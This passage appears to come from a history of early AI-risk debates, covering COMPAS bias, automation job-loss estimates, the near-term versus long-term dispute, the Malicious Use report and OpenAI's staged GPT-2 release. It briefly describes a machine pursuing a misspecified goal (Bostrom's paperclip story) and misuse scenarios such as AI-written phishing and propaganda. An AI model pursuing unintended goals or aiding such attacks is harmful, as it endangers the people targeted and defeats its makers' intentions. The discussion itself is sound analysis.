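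Arrest records reflect police work as well as defendants' conduct. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will arrest more of its residents for the same behaviour, and even a program that predicts those arrests perfectly will give the judge predictions that reflect the difference in policing. The Council made a similar point about hiring, where a model can reproduce the bias in an employer's past decisions by learning them accurately.

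Even passing a test may not show that a risk score is fair. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* describes how someone could make a score appear calibrated by ignoring relevant information, and compares this to redlining, the past practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods. A lender who scores everyone in a district by the district's average default rate might be accurate on average while turning away residents who would certainly repay. An outsider who saw only the scores and the results could not detect this, so someone would need the legal power to inspect the method. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, told ProPublica that courts should not allow risk assessments unless both sides could see all the data behind them.

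"Bias" therefore covered two kinds of harm. The gorilla labels and the errors reported in *Gender Shades* fit the accident sense of AI safety, and the Council's distinction between people and equipment was a poor reason to exclude them. Most of the COMPAS dispute does not fit that sense. The disparity may have surprised some officials before May 2016, but a county that kept using the scores afterward knew about it and chose to continue. Calling the result an accident would have obscured that choice.

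The remedies proposed in Congress combined the two. In September 2018 Will Hurd and Robin Kelly, the senior Republican and Democrat on a House subcommittee for information technology, listed four challenges from AI: workforce, privacy, bias and malicious use. To deal with bias, *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly 2018) recommended that public agencies use only "accountable and inspectable" algorithms for important decisions about people. Inspection would have helped a defendant like Zilly to challenge a score. It could not have settled the dispute over COMPAS, because the two sides disagreed about what fairness required even when looking at the same figures. Hurd and Kelly retold ProPublica's findings but not the company's defence.

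### Jobs lost to machines that work

The harms of AI can usefully be sorted by whether they come from a system's failure or its success. The gorilla labels came from failure. Extinction in Bostrom's paperclip story would too, because the machine achieves the goal it was given but not the one its makers intended. Job losses come from success, as when a lorry drives itself so well that it no longer needs a driver. The accident sense of AI safety therefore excludes job losses, however many people they affect.

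The test depends on whose purposes count. A haulage company that buys self-driving lorries gets what it wanted, but the driver never agreed to that purpose. The test also doesn't measure how bad a harm is or determine which one deserves attention first. It does reveal a tension between concerns about safety and job losses. The Council reported that AI experts at the White House workshops named worries about safety and control as one of the main factors limiting the use of AI in the real world. Progress on safety would remove that limit, so it could bring job losses sooner.

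The most widely quoted estimate of those losses came from Oxford, where Frey and Osborne (2013) calculated in *The Future of Employment* that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They began by judging, with a group of machine learning researchers, whether computer-controlled equipment could do all of the tasks in each of 70 occupations, given enough data. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

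Frey and Osborne used a government database that rated each occupation on nine abilities and conditions they thought would be hard for machines, including finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and work in cramped spaces. They trained a classifier on the 70 labelled occupations to learn how the ratings related to the labels, then used it to calculate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations in their data. They counted an occupation as high risk if its probability was above 0.7. The 47 per cent is the share of American workers who held high-risk jobs in 2010. Another 19 per cent were at medium risk and 33 per cent at low risk.

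To check the method, they trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one that was not, the classifier would rank them in the right order about 89 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the experts' judgements were consistent with the ratings, but the test could not show whether the judgements were correct, because it compared the classifier's output with the experts' labels and not with what later happened to the jobs.

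Frey and Osborne also said that they were not trying to forecast how the mix of occupations would change. They estimated which existing jobs machines might become able to do, not whether employers would buy the machines or what new work might appear. People who read the 47 per cent as a forecast of unemployment were mistaken, because the study had not calculated one.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, three other economists, criticised the assumption that technology automates whole occupations rather than single tasks in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). Suppose a country has 100 bookkeepers and the classifier gives bookkeeping a 0.8 probability of automation. Frey and Osborne's method puts all 100 at high risk. But a survey might show that 30 of them enter figures all day, while the other 70 also advise clients and negotiate with suppliers. A method that looks at individual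 jobs could then count only the 30. Using this kind of method, Arntz and colleagues estimated that 9 per cent of American jobs were at high risk.

In March 2018 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a third estimate. Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, built on Frey and Osborne's expert judgements but applied them to individual jobs, using a survey of adults' skills. They found that about 14 per cent of jobs in 32 countries had a more than 70 per cent chance of being automated, or more than 66 million workers, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). GeekWire reported that the study drew on 4,656 individual observations, compared with 70 data points in 2013.

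Most of the gap between 47 and 14 per cent comes from whether the economists assumed that everyone with the same job title does the same work. Both studies used the same cut-off, so that can't explain the gap, and neither can the choice of countries. In the OECD's results, jobs in English-speaking countries were less automatable than those in many others, so comparing only the United States should have widened the gap. Neither figure measured how many people would lose their jobs.

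In 2021, the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* found that total employment had grown over the previous decade in all 21 countries it studied. It grew by 18 per cent in occupations at low risk of automation and by 6 per cent in those at high risk. The OECD's policy brief on the study adds that employment later grew faster in countries that had faced more risk in 2012. The earlier risk estimates had thus identified the kinds of work that would grow slowly, but they were a poor guide to whether a country would lose jobs. These results predate the release of ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about the effects of newer systems.

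Because job losses were seen as an economic matter, a different group also dealt with them. In October 2016 the Council wrote that these questions were "best addressed by a separate White House working group" and recommended a further report on jobs by the end of the year. The White House published that report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, in December. The subjects had been less strictly separated at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, where economists and people worried about superintelligence shared a programme.

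By 2018 legislators had a wide range of forecasts to choose from. Hurd and Kelly cited the 47 per cent and 14 per cent estimates, a McKinsey estimate that up to a third of workers in the United States and Germany might need new occupations, and a Deloitte study of 140 years of British census data in which technology had created more jobs than it destroyed. They did not choose between these forecasts. In response to all of them, they called for more spending on education and retraining, which would help workers adapt to the machines but would not change how anyone designed or used the machines.

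## The near-term and long-term division, and the charge of distraction

By 2018, people who wrote about the dangers of AI often divided them into near-term problems, such as biased court software, lost privacy and driverless car crashes, and long-term ones, such as extinction by a superintelligent machine. People labelled researchers the same way, placing those who studied fairness in a near-term camp and those at MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute in a long-term one. Some in the near-term camp thought the long-term camp did harm by drawing attention away from people whom AI was already hurting.

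### What the two labels measured

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) compared definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" and found that writers used different criteria, sometimes within a single definition. The policy researcher Miles Brundage had defined near-term issues as those society was already "grappling with" and long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. The near-term category depends on when a problem occurs and the long-term one on how advanced the AI is, so job losses could fit both.

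Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions. *Capabilities* refers to how advanced the AI is, *impacts* to how far into the future its effects reach, *certainty* to how well people understand a problem, and *extremity* to how large the harm could be. Each is a scale with many points between near and far. A single technology can score very differently on the four scales, as in the case of a recommender system, such as the program that chooses which video a website plays next.

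A recommender is near-term in its capabilities, because it is narrow AI that people were already using every day in 2018. Its impacts can be immediate, as when a teenager goes to bed an hour late, or decades away. If a generation gets its news from whatever keeps people watching, voters may stop agreeing on basic facts, and that could be very hard to reverse. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting the lasting effects of systems that already existed.

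Certainty varies just as much. The company can measure how long people watch, but it is harder to tell whether the recommendations make people's politics more extreme, since people with extreme politics also look for extreme videos. The effect on elections in 2040 is a guess. As for the extremity of the impact, ten wasted minutes a day hardly matter to one person, but across 100 million users they add up to about 1,900 years of attention.

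Even that falls far short of extinction, but the two may be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can make other threats to humanity worse. For instance, people who no longer trusted any news source might ignore warnings about a deadly pandemic.

Both camps might study the same video recommender, so knowing who studies it doesn't settle whether it is a near-term or long-term problem. A fairness researcher might ask whether it hides videos by members of some group. Someone worried about superintelligence might study it as a simple case of a machine with the wrong goal, because it is built to increase time spent watching, which isn't the same as what viewers want.

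Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that certainty and extremity mostly described people's reasons for choosing a problem. Moral beliefs mattered too, since two researchers could agree on every fact about AI and still choose different work because one believed that society should help the worst off first. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" hid such disagreements. In the dispute between Etzioni and Bostrom, for example, people argued about when superintelligence would arrive, although the two men differed more on whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

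### Crawford's accusation

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made the best-known version of the charge of distraction in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a New York Times article of June 2016. She wrote that warnings about superintelligence by people such as Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called the worry "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", such as the sexism, racism and other discrimination built into machine learning. She ended by saying that "the threats are here" for people who already faced bias, while the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps an "artificially intelligent apex predator".

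That October, Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo repeated the charge in the journal Nature and were more specific about the work that needed doing. Hospitals and courts were already using AI, they wrote, yet researchers had no agreed method for assessing its lasting effects on people. One of their examples was a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases but recommended sending people with asthma home, although they were at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as needing further care. Finding the fault required knowledge of both the hospital's practices and the model.

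The charge of distraction is that people have limited attention, money and talent to devote to the harms of AI, and talk of superintelligence takes some of these away from harms that exist now. On this view, because the existing harms are certain and fall mostly on people with little power, the talk does damage even if the people engaged in it mean well.

Crawford and Calo gave good evidence that existing harms were real and unevenly spread. They gave much less for the claim that superintelligence was taking resources away. They noted that thought experiments had dominated public debate, but they had no figures for research left undone as a result. The millions of dollars Crawford cited show that donors cared about superintelligence, but not that the same donors would otherwise have paid for studies of bias.

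### Attention, money and talent

Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018) by asking which resources the two kinds of work competed for. She largely conceded the point about the press. She thought most articles on advanced AI were alarmist, ignored the real arguments, and had led some researchers to dismiss the risk. She would be "very happy if the media stopped writing about superintelligence altogether" and covered today's systems instead. She and Crawford therefore wanted much the same change in press coverage, though Krakovna also wanted it for the sake of research on superintelligence.

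Krakovna disputed the claim that long-term safety work took money from work on current problems. Much of the funding for work on advanced AI came from donors such as Musk and Open Philanthropy, who were unlikely to pay for safety work that applied only to current systems. She compared the two fields to "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". The Future of Life Institute's first grants had even paid for some work on current economic and legal problems.

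Whether Krakovna was right depends on what donors would otherwise have done with their money. Suppose a foundation gives 10 million dollars to research on superintelligence. If it would otherwise have spent the money on preventing pandemics, research on bias loses nothing, but if a fifth would have gone to bias, that research loses 2 million. Her answer is plausible for donors with a particular interest in advanced AI, but weaker for a government research council or a company ethics team, where one official may have to choose between the two kinds of proposal. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports that the near-term camp still complained of an imbalance in resources and that some in the long-term camp denied it.

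Krakovna thought that work on advanced AI had so far drawn away a negligible number of researchers because the field was tiny. The two kinds of problem also attracted different people, since someone who cared most about social justice would probably choose algorithmic bias and someone who cared most about the distant future would choose superintelligence.

Later evidence partly fits this account. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. In their co-author network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. The fields were less separate than that figure suggests, since 51 per cent of researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both. The fields had also produced almost equal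 numbers of papers, 2,874 on safety alone and 2,959 on ethics alone, so ethics research had clearly not dwindled. Co-authorship data cannot show, however, what safety researchers would have studied if Bostrom had not written his books.

Krakovna assumed that press attention was scarce, but even that is uncertain. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that interest in one problem can either take attention from a related problem or bring more attention to both. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month on the harms of AI, 20 of them about extinction. If the number on extinction doubles and the total stays at 100, articles on other harms fall from 80 to 60. If the number on extinction doubles but alarm about it also makes editors more interested in AI generally, and the total rises to 130, articles on other harms rise to 90.

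Häggström, a mathematician who mostly sympathizes with AI safety in the extinction sense, thinks the early evidence points to the second possibility. Attention to AI ethics rose substantially during 2023, after a surge of publicity about extinction that spring. He admits that this proves little about cause. ChatGPT had also raised interest in everything about AI at the time. He also cites an experiment by Friedrich (2023), in which people who first read about AI safety concerns became more willing to support action on ethical problems.

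Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the distraction argument step by step in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They also found it largely unsupported, partly because politicians had continued to act on current harms. That shows that attention to those harms had survived, but not that it was as great as it would have been without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make companies clean up their training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction.

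### Do certain harms come first?

Crawford's argument also depends on the idea that harms which are certain deserve attention before speculative ones. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticised that idea in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argued from general principles of risk management and asked why anyone should have to choose between the two kinds of risk.

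An unlikely danger can have a higher expected harm than a certain one. A one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, while a program that is certain to treat 1,000 people unfairly harms only those 1,000.

But the calculation needs a probability of extinction, which nobody in 2018 could measure. It also leaves out whether the work would help. An engineer who spends a year correcting the pneumonia model will probably save some patients, while a year spent on the safety of a machine that nobody knows how to build may save no one. Ng made this objection, and it is a better reason to prefer present problems than the fact that they are certain.

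The arithmetic also leaves out Crawford's point about who suffers. Someone can accept all of these numbers and still work on biased court scores while believing that society owes most to its worst-off members. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute noted an irony. People oppose racial bias because they believe all lives have equal value, but if future lives count equally too, the same belief can lead someone to neglect racial bias in favour of humanity's survival. He acknowledged that this way of setting priorities can seem harsh.

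Crawford's remark about affluent white men raised the separate issue of who had the power to set the agenda. A small and privileged group may overlook harms that its members never experience. That is a good reason to bring other people into the debate, but it doesn't show that the group is wrong about superintelligence, which would kill the poor along with everyone else. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend separating the evaluation of a risk from the politics around it.

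### Proposals for a truce

Baum (2016) had answered Crawford's article within four months, arguing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that nobody had to choose between near-term and long-term threats because some measures would reduce both. In his longer 2018 paper, he called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists" and tried to explain why they disagreed. Presentist researchers liked working on real systems they could test, and many feared that speculating would hurt their reputations. Some futurists wanted to build a general intelligence. Others began from a moral concern for future generations and came to AI because it might affect them.

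Baum wanted to replace this division with another. "Societalists", in his terms, develop AI for the benefit of society, and "intellectualists" develop it for its own sake. Presentists and futurists who cared about society could then work together on three things:

- persuading more AI researchers to take responsibility for the effects of their work
- technical research that applies to both current and future systems, such as the accident problems that Amodei and colleagues had described
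- policy, where dealing with today's systems would give governments experience and expert staff for later ones

He even rewrote the passage from Crawford's article so that the distraction was "intellectual triumphalism", the habit of celebrating AI as a scientific achievement without asking what it does to people. In his version, this habit drew attention away from extinction risk as well as discrimination.

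The plan works best where one piece of work serves both purposes. It doesn't settle how a foundation should divide a grant between an audit of court software and a study of off switches, and Baum expected societalists to continue arguing about such choices. He advised emphasising near-term problems because they were easier to interest people in, and hoped that some of the people who joined would come to care about the long term. This gave presentists a reason to be wary, since a researcher who had spent years on biased court scores might have disliked being treated as a possible convert.

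In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, the Cambridge researchers Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) went further and called the divide a mistake. They gave each side a practical reason to take an interest in the other. People worried about the long term should watch current policy, they argued, because today's rules, research directions and partnerships could strongly affect what happens later. For example, if a government had set up an office in 2019 to inspect hiring software, it might later have had inspectors who could examine a far more capable system. People worried about the short term could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning.

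This is a good case for cooperation, but it doesn't refute the charge of distraction, because connected projects can still compete for the same money. A later University of Cambridge note, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, suggests spending more of that money on the years in between. A technology's effects are hard to predict early on and hard to change once they are obvious, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. The note therefore recommends studying effects 5 to 15 years ahead, which might be both predictable and still avoidable.

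In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. Someone worried about biased hiring and someone worried about superintelligence could both vote for a law requiring companies to test their systems before release, without settling their argument.

Few researchers took up these invitations. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety, published up to July 2025, and used a language model to classify how each dealt with the other field. Of these papers, 95.4 per cent did not engage seriously with it. Much of this is ordinary specialisation, since someone who writes about a robot's sensors has no particular reason to discuss justice. Still, only 59 papers brought the two fields' concerns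 together in the way the peacemakers had hoped.

Open hostility was even rarer in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 32 papers that rejected the other field's whole approach. These made up 1.48 per cent of the ethics papers and 0.34 per cent of the safety papers. Häggström also noticed this imbalance, having expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention but found that nearly all the demands for silence came from AI ethics.

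### Why "long-term" was misleading

Some people who worried about extinction also objected to the label "long-term" because it suggested that the danger was far away. Many of them had meant only that the consequences would last, as those of extinction would even if it happened next year.

Anyone who read "long-term" in 2018 as permission to wait had misunderstood it, but the confusion did less harm while most forecasts put the decisive advances far in the future. According to Häggström, people in the field still usually expected those advances to be decades away in 2020 and 2021. By 2024 many estimates had fallen to less than ten years, and he proposed dropping the term. The case for doing so has since become stronger. In their update of November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

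"Near-term" was misleading too. Bristow and colleagues point out that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and that the label can make people who work on them seem short-sighted. By 2018 New York State had been using this "near-term" technology on people on probation for 17 years. Bristow and colleagues also object to reserving the word "safety" for extinction, because it implies that biased policing is not a matter of safety for the people it affects.

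Forecasts that superintelligence will arrive sooner weaken one version of the distraction argument, that it is too remote to deserve any resources, but they don't affect the claim that talking about it takes resources from something else.

### Testing the charge on the public

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of that claim directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

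In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how serious they would be.

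The table compares people who read about existential threats with the control group. The number in brackets is a P value, the probability of finding a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these values because they tested many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
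|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Seriousness of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

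Only one of the results for immediate harms is negative, the direction expected if the headlines had distracted people. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats rated immediate harms 0.42 points less serious, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect did not appear again in the third study, which was larger. Whichever headlines they had read, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

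The paper's title slightly overstates these results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which leaves room for a small effect. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* is less careful, citing the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

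The experiments can't establish that much, because the main results come from ratings. A participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a foundation that spends money on one has less for the other. The first two studies also asked participants to rank the risks, which does force a choice, but the published article concentrates on the ratings. Participants also read five headlines once, whereas Crawford was complaining about years of publicity. They took part in 2024, when most people had heard of ChatGPT, so they may have reacted differently from readers in 2016.

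*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle whether it affects funding, expertise or the attention of regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

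Distraction is more plausible in a legislature than in a survey because a legislature's time is limited. A committee that holds ten hearings a year and gives three of them to extinction has seven left for everything else, however worried its members are about bias. Finding out whether this happened would require comparing hearing schedules, calls for grant proposals and draft laws from before and after extinction became a popular subject. Some legislators have at least accepted the argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

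## Misuse of AI, and the difference between safety and security

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, as when a fraudster imitates a customer's voice to deceive a bank. In most of the cases that the near-term and long-term camps argued about, the harm was unintended. Photo software offended people by mistake, and the maker of Bostrom's paperclip machine would not have meant it to kill anyone.

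### Accidents and adversaries

Safety means preventing unintended harm, while security means preventing harm by an adversary, who intends it and looks for ways around the defenses. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference with an example. Suppose Alice sends Bob the number 250 over a noisy line. She can add a checksum, a number calculated from the message. A very simple checksum is the sum of the digits, here 7. If noise turns 250 into 290, the digits add up to 11, and Bob knows that something went wrong. But an adversary who changes the number to 950 can also change the checksum to 14, and Bob will notice nothing. To detect such changes, Alice and Bob need a code that they calculate with a secret key.

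A driverless car that handles ordinary traffic well but lets a hacker take control remotely is safe but not secure. If the hacker then crashes it, the security breach has caused a safety failure.

Amodei and colleagues had kept security separate from AI safety, but the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 included malicious use, as Lin and colleagues point out.

### The Malicious Use report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), the best-known work on misuse from these years, appeared on 20 February 2018. It examined how to forecast, prevent and limit harm from the misuse of AI. Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk led the work, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier. The paper had 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to *How to Prepare for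 the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018). They included people from OpenAI, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, the think tank Center for a New American Security, the security company Endgame and several universities. Dario Amodei and Roman Yampolskiy were among the co-authors. The Future of Life Institute provided some of the funding.

Brundage and colleagues defined AI safety as the effort to make systems reliably do what their designers and users intend without causing unintended harm. They said their report was about intentional harm, which falls outside that definition. Several prominent AI safety researchers were among its co-authors.

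The central argument was that AI could lower the cost of attacks that are both widespread and convincing. Attackers usually have to choose between reaching many people and deceiving each one well. Suppose a criminal sends a million identical emails and fools one person in 100,000, or ten people in total. Writing personally to 50 people might fool one in ten, or five people. A program that could write a million equally convincing personal emails would fool 100,000. Researchers at the company ZeroFox had already built a system that wrote tailored tweets, and many recipients clicked on the links. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack in which criminals had used AI, but they expected such attacks soon.

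They sorted the threats into three domains and illustrated them with short fictional scenarios:

- *Digital security* covers attacks on computers and data. In one scenario, an AI system works out from an administrator's online profile that she likes model trains, and criminals use an infected brochure about them to steal her password.
- *Physical security* covers attacks on people and infrastructure. An assassin hides a bomb in an ordinary cleaning robot, which joins a ministry's own robots and explodes when it recognises the finance minister. Other scenarios involve swarms of armed drones.
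- *Political security* covers surveillance, propaganda and deception. Police detain a man at work because a prediction system has flagged his angry posts and his purchases for a protest. Elsewhere, forgers make realistic videos of leaders saying things they never said.

The four recommendations were more modest than the scenarios. The first was that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. The second was that AI researchers should take seriously that their work is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm, and should warn those affected when they foresee a harmful use. The third was that the field should borrow good practice from older fields such as computer security, where "red teams" attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. The fourth was that more kinds of people should take part in the discussion.

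Brundage and colleagues were more tentative about limiting what researchers publish. They asked whether some results needed a risk assessment before publication, whether companies could let customers use a model without handing it over, and whether researchers might share certain findings only with trusted organisations. They also warned against using fear of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

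### A danger that governments already understood

Misuse was a convenient subject for institutes concerned with extinction, because a minister who thought superintelligence was science fiction could still worry about phishing and drones. Governments already had police forces, intelligence agencies and hacking laws to deal with these threats. Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Brundage spoke of criminals, repression and "superhuman hacking". By September, Hurd and Kelly had included malicious use in their list of challenges for Congress.

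Brundage and colleagues discuss the longer term only briefly, mainly in their conclusion, where they warn that highly capable systems might one day have a "just add your own goals" property, so that anyone who obtained one could use it to cause enormous harm. Some of the measures they wanted others to study, such as monitoring computer hardware, could also help to prevent extinction. This overlap fits Baum's advice to start with problems that interest people more easily. It doesn't show that misuse was a pretext, since the authors stated their affiliations openly and several specialised in cybersecurity or weapons.

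Journalists concentrated on the scenarios. SiliconANGLE warned in the headline of *It's true, says new report* (2018) that if people were not careful, AI would "go 'Black Mirror'", a reference to the dystopian television series. Gizmodo described threats over the next "five to ten years", a longer period than the report covered.

The columnist Kenan Malik responded more carefully in the Observer. In *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence*, Malik (2018) welcomed the attention to existing technology after years of what he regarded as apocalyptic stories. But he thought the cleaning robot showed only that the ministry had failed to check for explosives, since a person could carry a bomb too. He argued that terrorists had lately done more damage by driving cars into crowds than with advanced technology, that Photoshop had long let people fake pictures, and that people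 believed fake news for social reasons. He feared that the remedies, more surveillance and secret research, might be as bad as the threats.

Malik's criticism is convincing for the robot example, where AI adds little to an old kind of attack. It is less convincing for phishing, where the number of victims could grow enormously even if the trick stayed the same. Malik also made the proposals on secrecy sound firmer than they were. Brundage and colleagues had themselves listed state surveillance of dissenters among the threats.

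Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, one of the report's authors, raised a different objection in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). By February 2019 it had become common to divide the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. They argued that this leaves out harms that arise from the situation technology creates. For example, if AI made it easier to find submarines that carry nuclear missiles, a country that feared losing its submarines might fire first in a crisis, even though the AI worked properly and nobody misused it. The Malicious Use report had called such dangers real and urgent but excluded them from its scope. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted historians and social scientists to study these dangers, because correcting one engineer or catching one criminal would not remove them.

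### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI put some of the report's ideas about publication into practice. Amodei, Brundage and Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, had worked on the report and also co-wrote OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It described GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the text of eight million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening, GPT-2 could continue for a page or more, though it sometimes repeated itself or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

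AI researchers usually published their models, but OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, its training code and its data. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It released only a much smaller version and called this an experiment, admitting that it was not sure the decision was right. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects in between.

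| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | concern about malicious uses of the full model |
| May | 355 million | more risk than with the first version, but substantially less than with the full one |
| 20 August | 774 million | conversations with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

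OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 early with outside researchers. In a Cornell study that OpenAI cited in August, 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would. By November, Cornell's readers had rated the full model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but not that any had tried.

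OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but it estimated that a usable system would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. If a website received a million posts a day, 10,000 of them written by machines, a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds would catch 9,500 machine posts but wrongly flag 49,500 human ones.

OpenAI found no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused, but this finding is hard to interpret. Staged release may have helped, GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to interest criminals, or criminals may have used it without being noticed. OpenAI conceded that it could not know about every threat.

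### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many researchers were unimpressed from the start. François Chollet, who created the deep learning software Keras, was among those who called OpenAI's decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. The AI researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait, in an exchange that Zeus News describes. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics who worked on language reacted largely negatively and that some saw nothing special in the model.

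OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they waited until 14 February to publish. The Next Web considers this normal practice but blames it for the wave of stories about an AI too dangerous to release. The briefing shows that OpenAI wanted coverage, as most companies do when they announce something, but not that its fear of misuse was insincere. Its nine months of work with outside researchers suggests that the fear was real.

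Commentators disagreed about whether withholding the model did any good. In The Gradient's *OpenAI*, Hugh Zhang argued for releasing it, expecting people to become sceptical of machine-written text as they had of edited photographs. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media was easier to make than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated the model, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that secrecy did more to slow research on countermeasures than to stop replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting text they had generated. Oren Etzioni applauded the gradual release, which his own institute had copied for a similar model, but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted".

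*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release, but that it can easily fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, and someone leaked the model itself 12 days later.

### Was it a safety decision?

OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 model mainly because it was concerned about deliberate abuse, which is not a safety problem if safety means preventing accidents. A model that writes spam for a spammer is doing what its user wants. OpenAI also mentioned biased language, which a model can produce without a malicious user.

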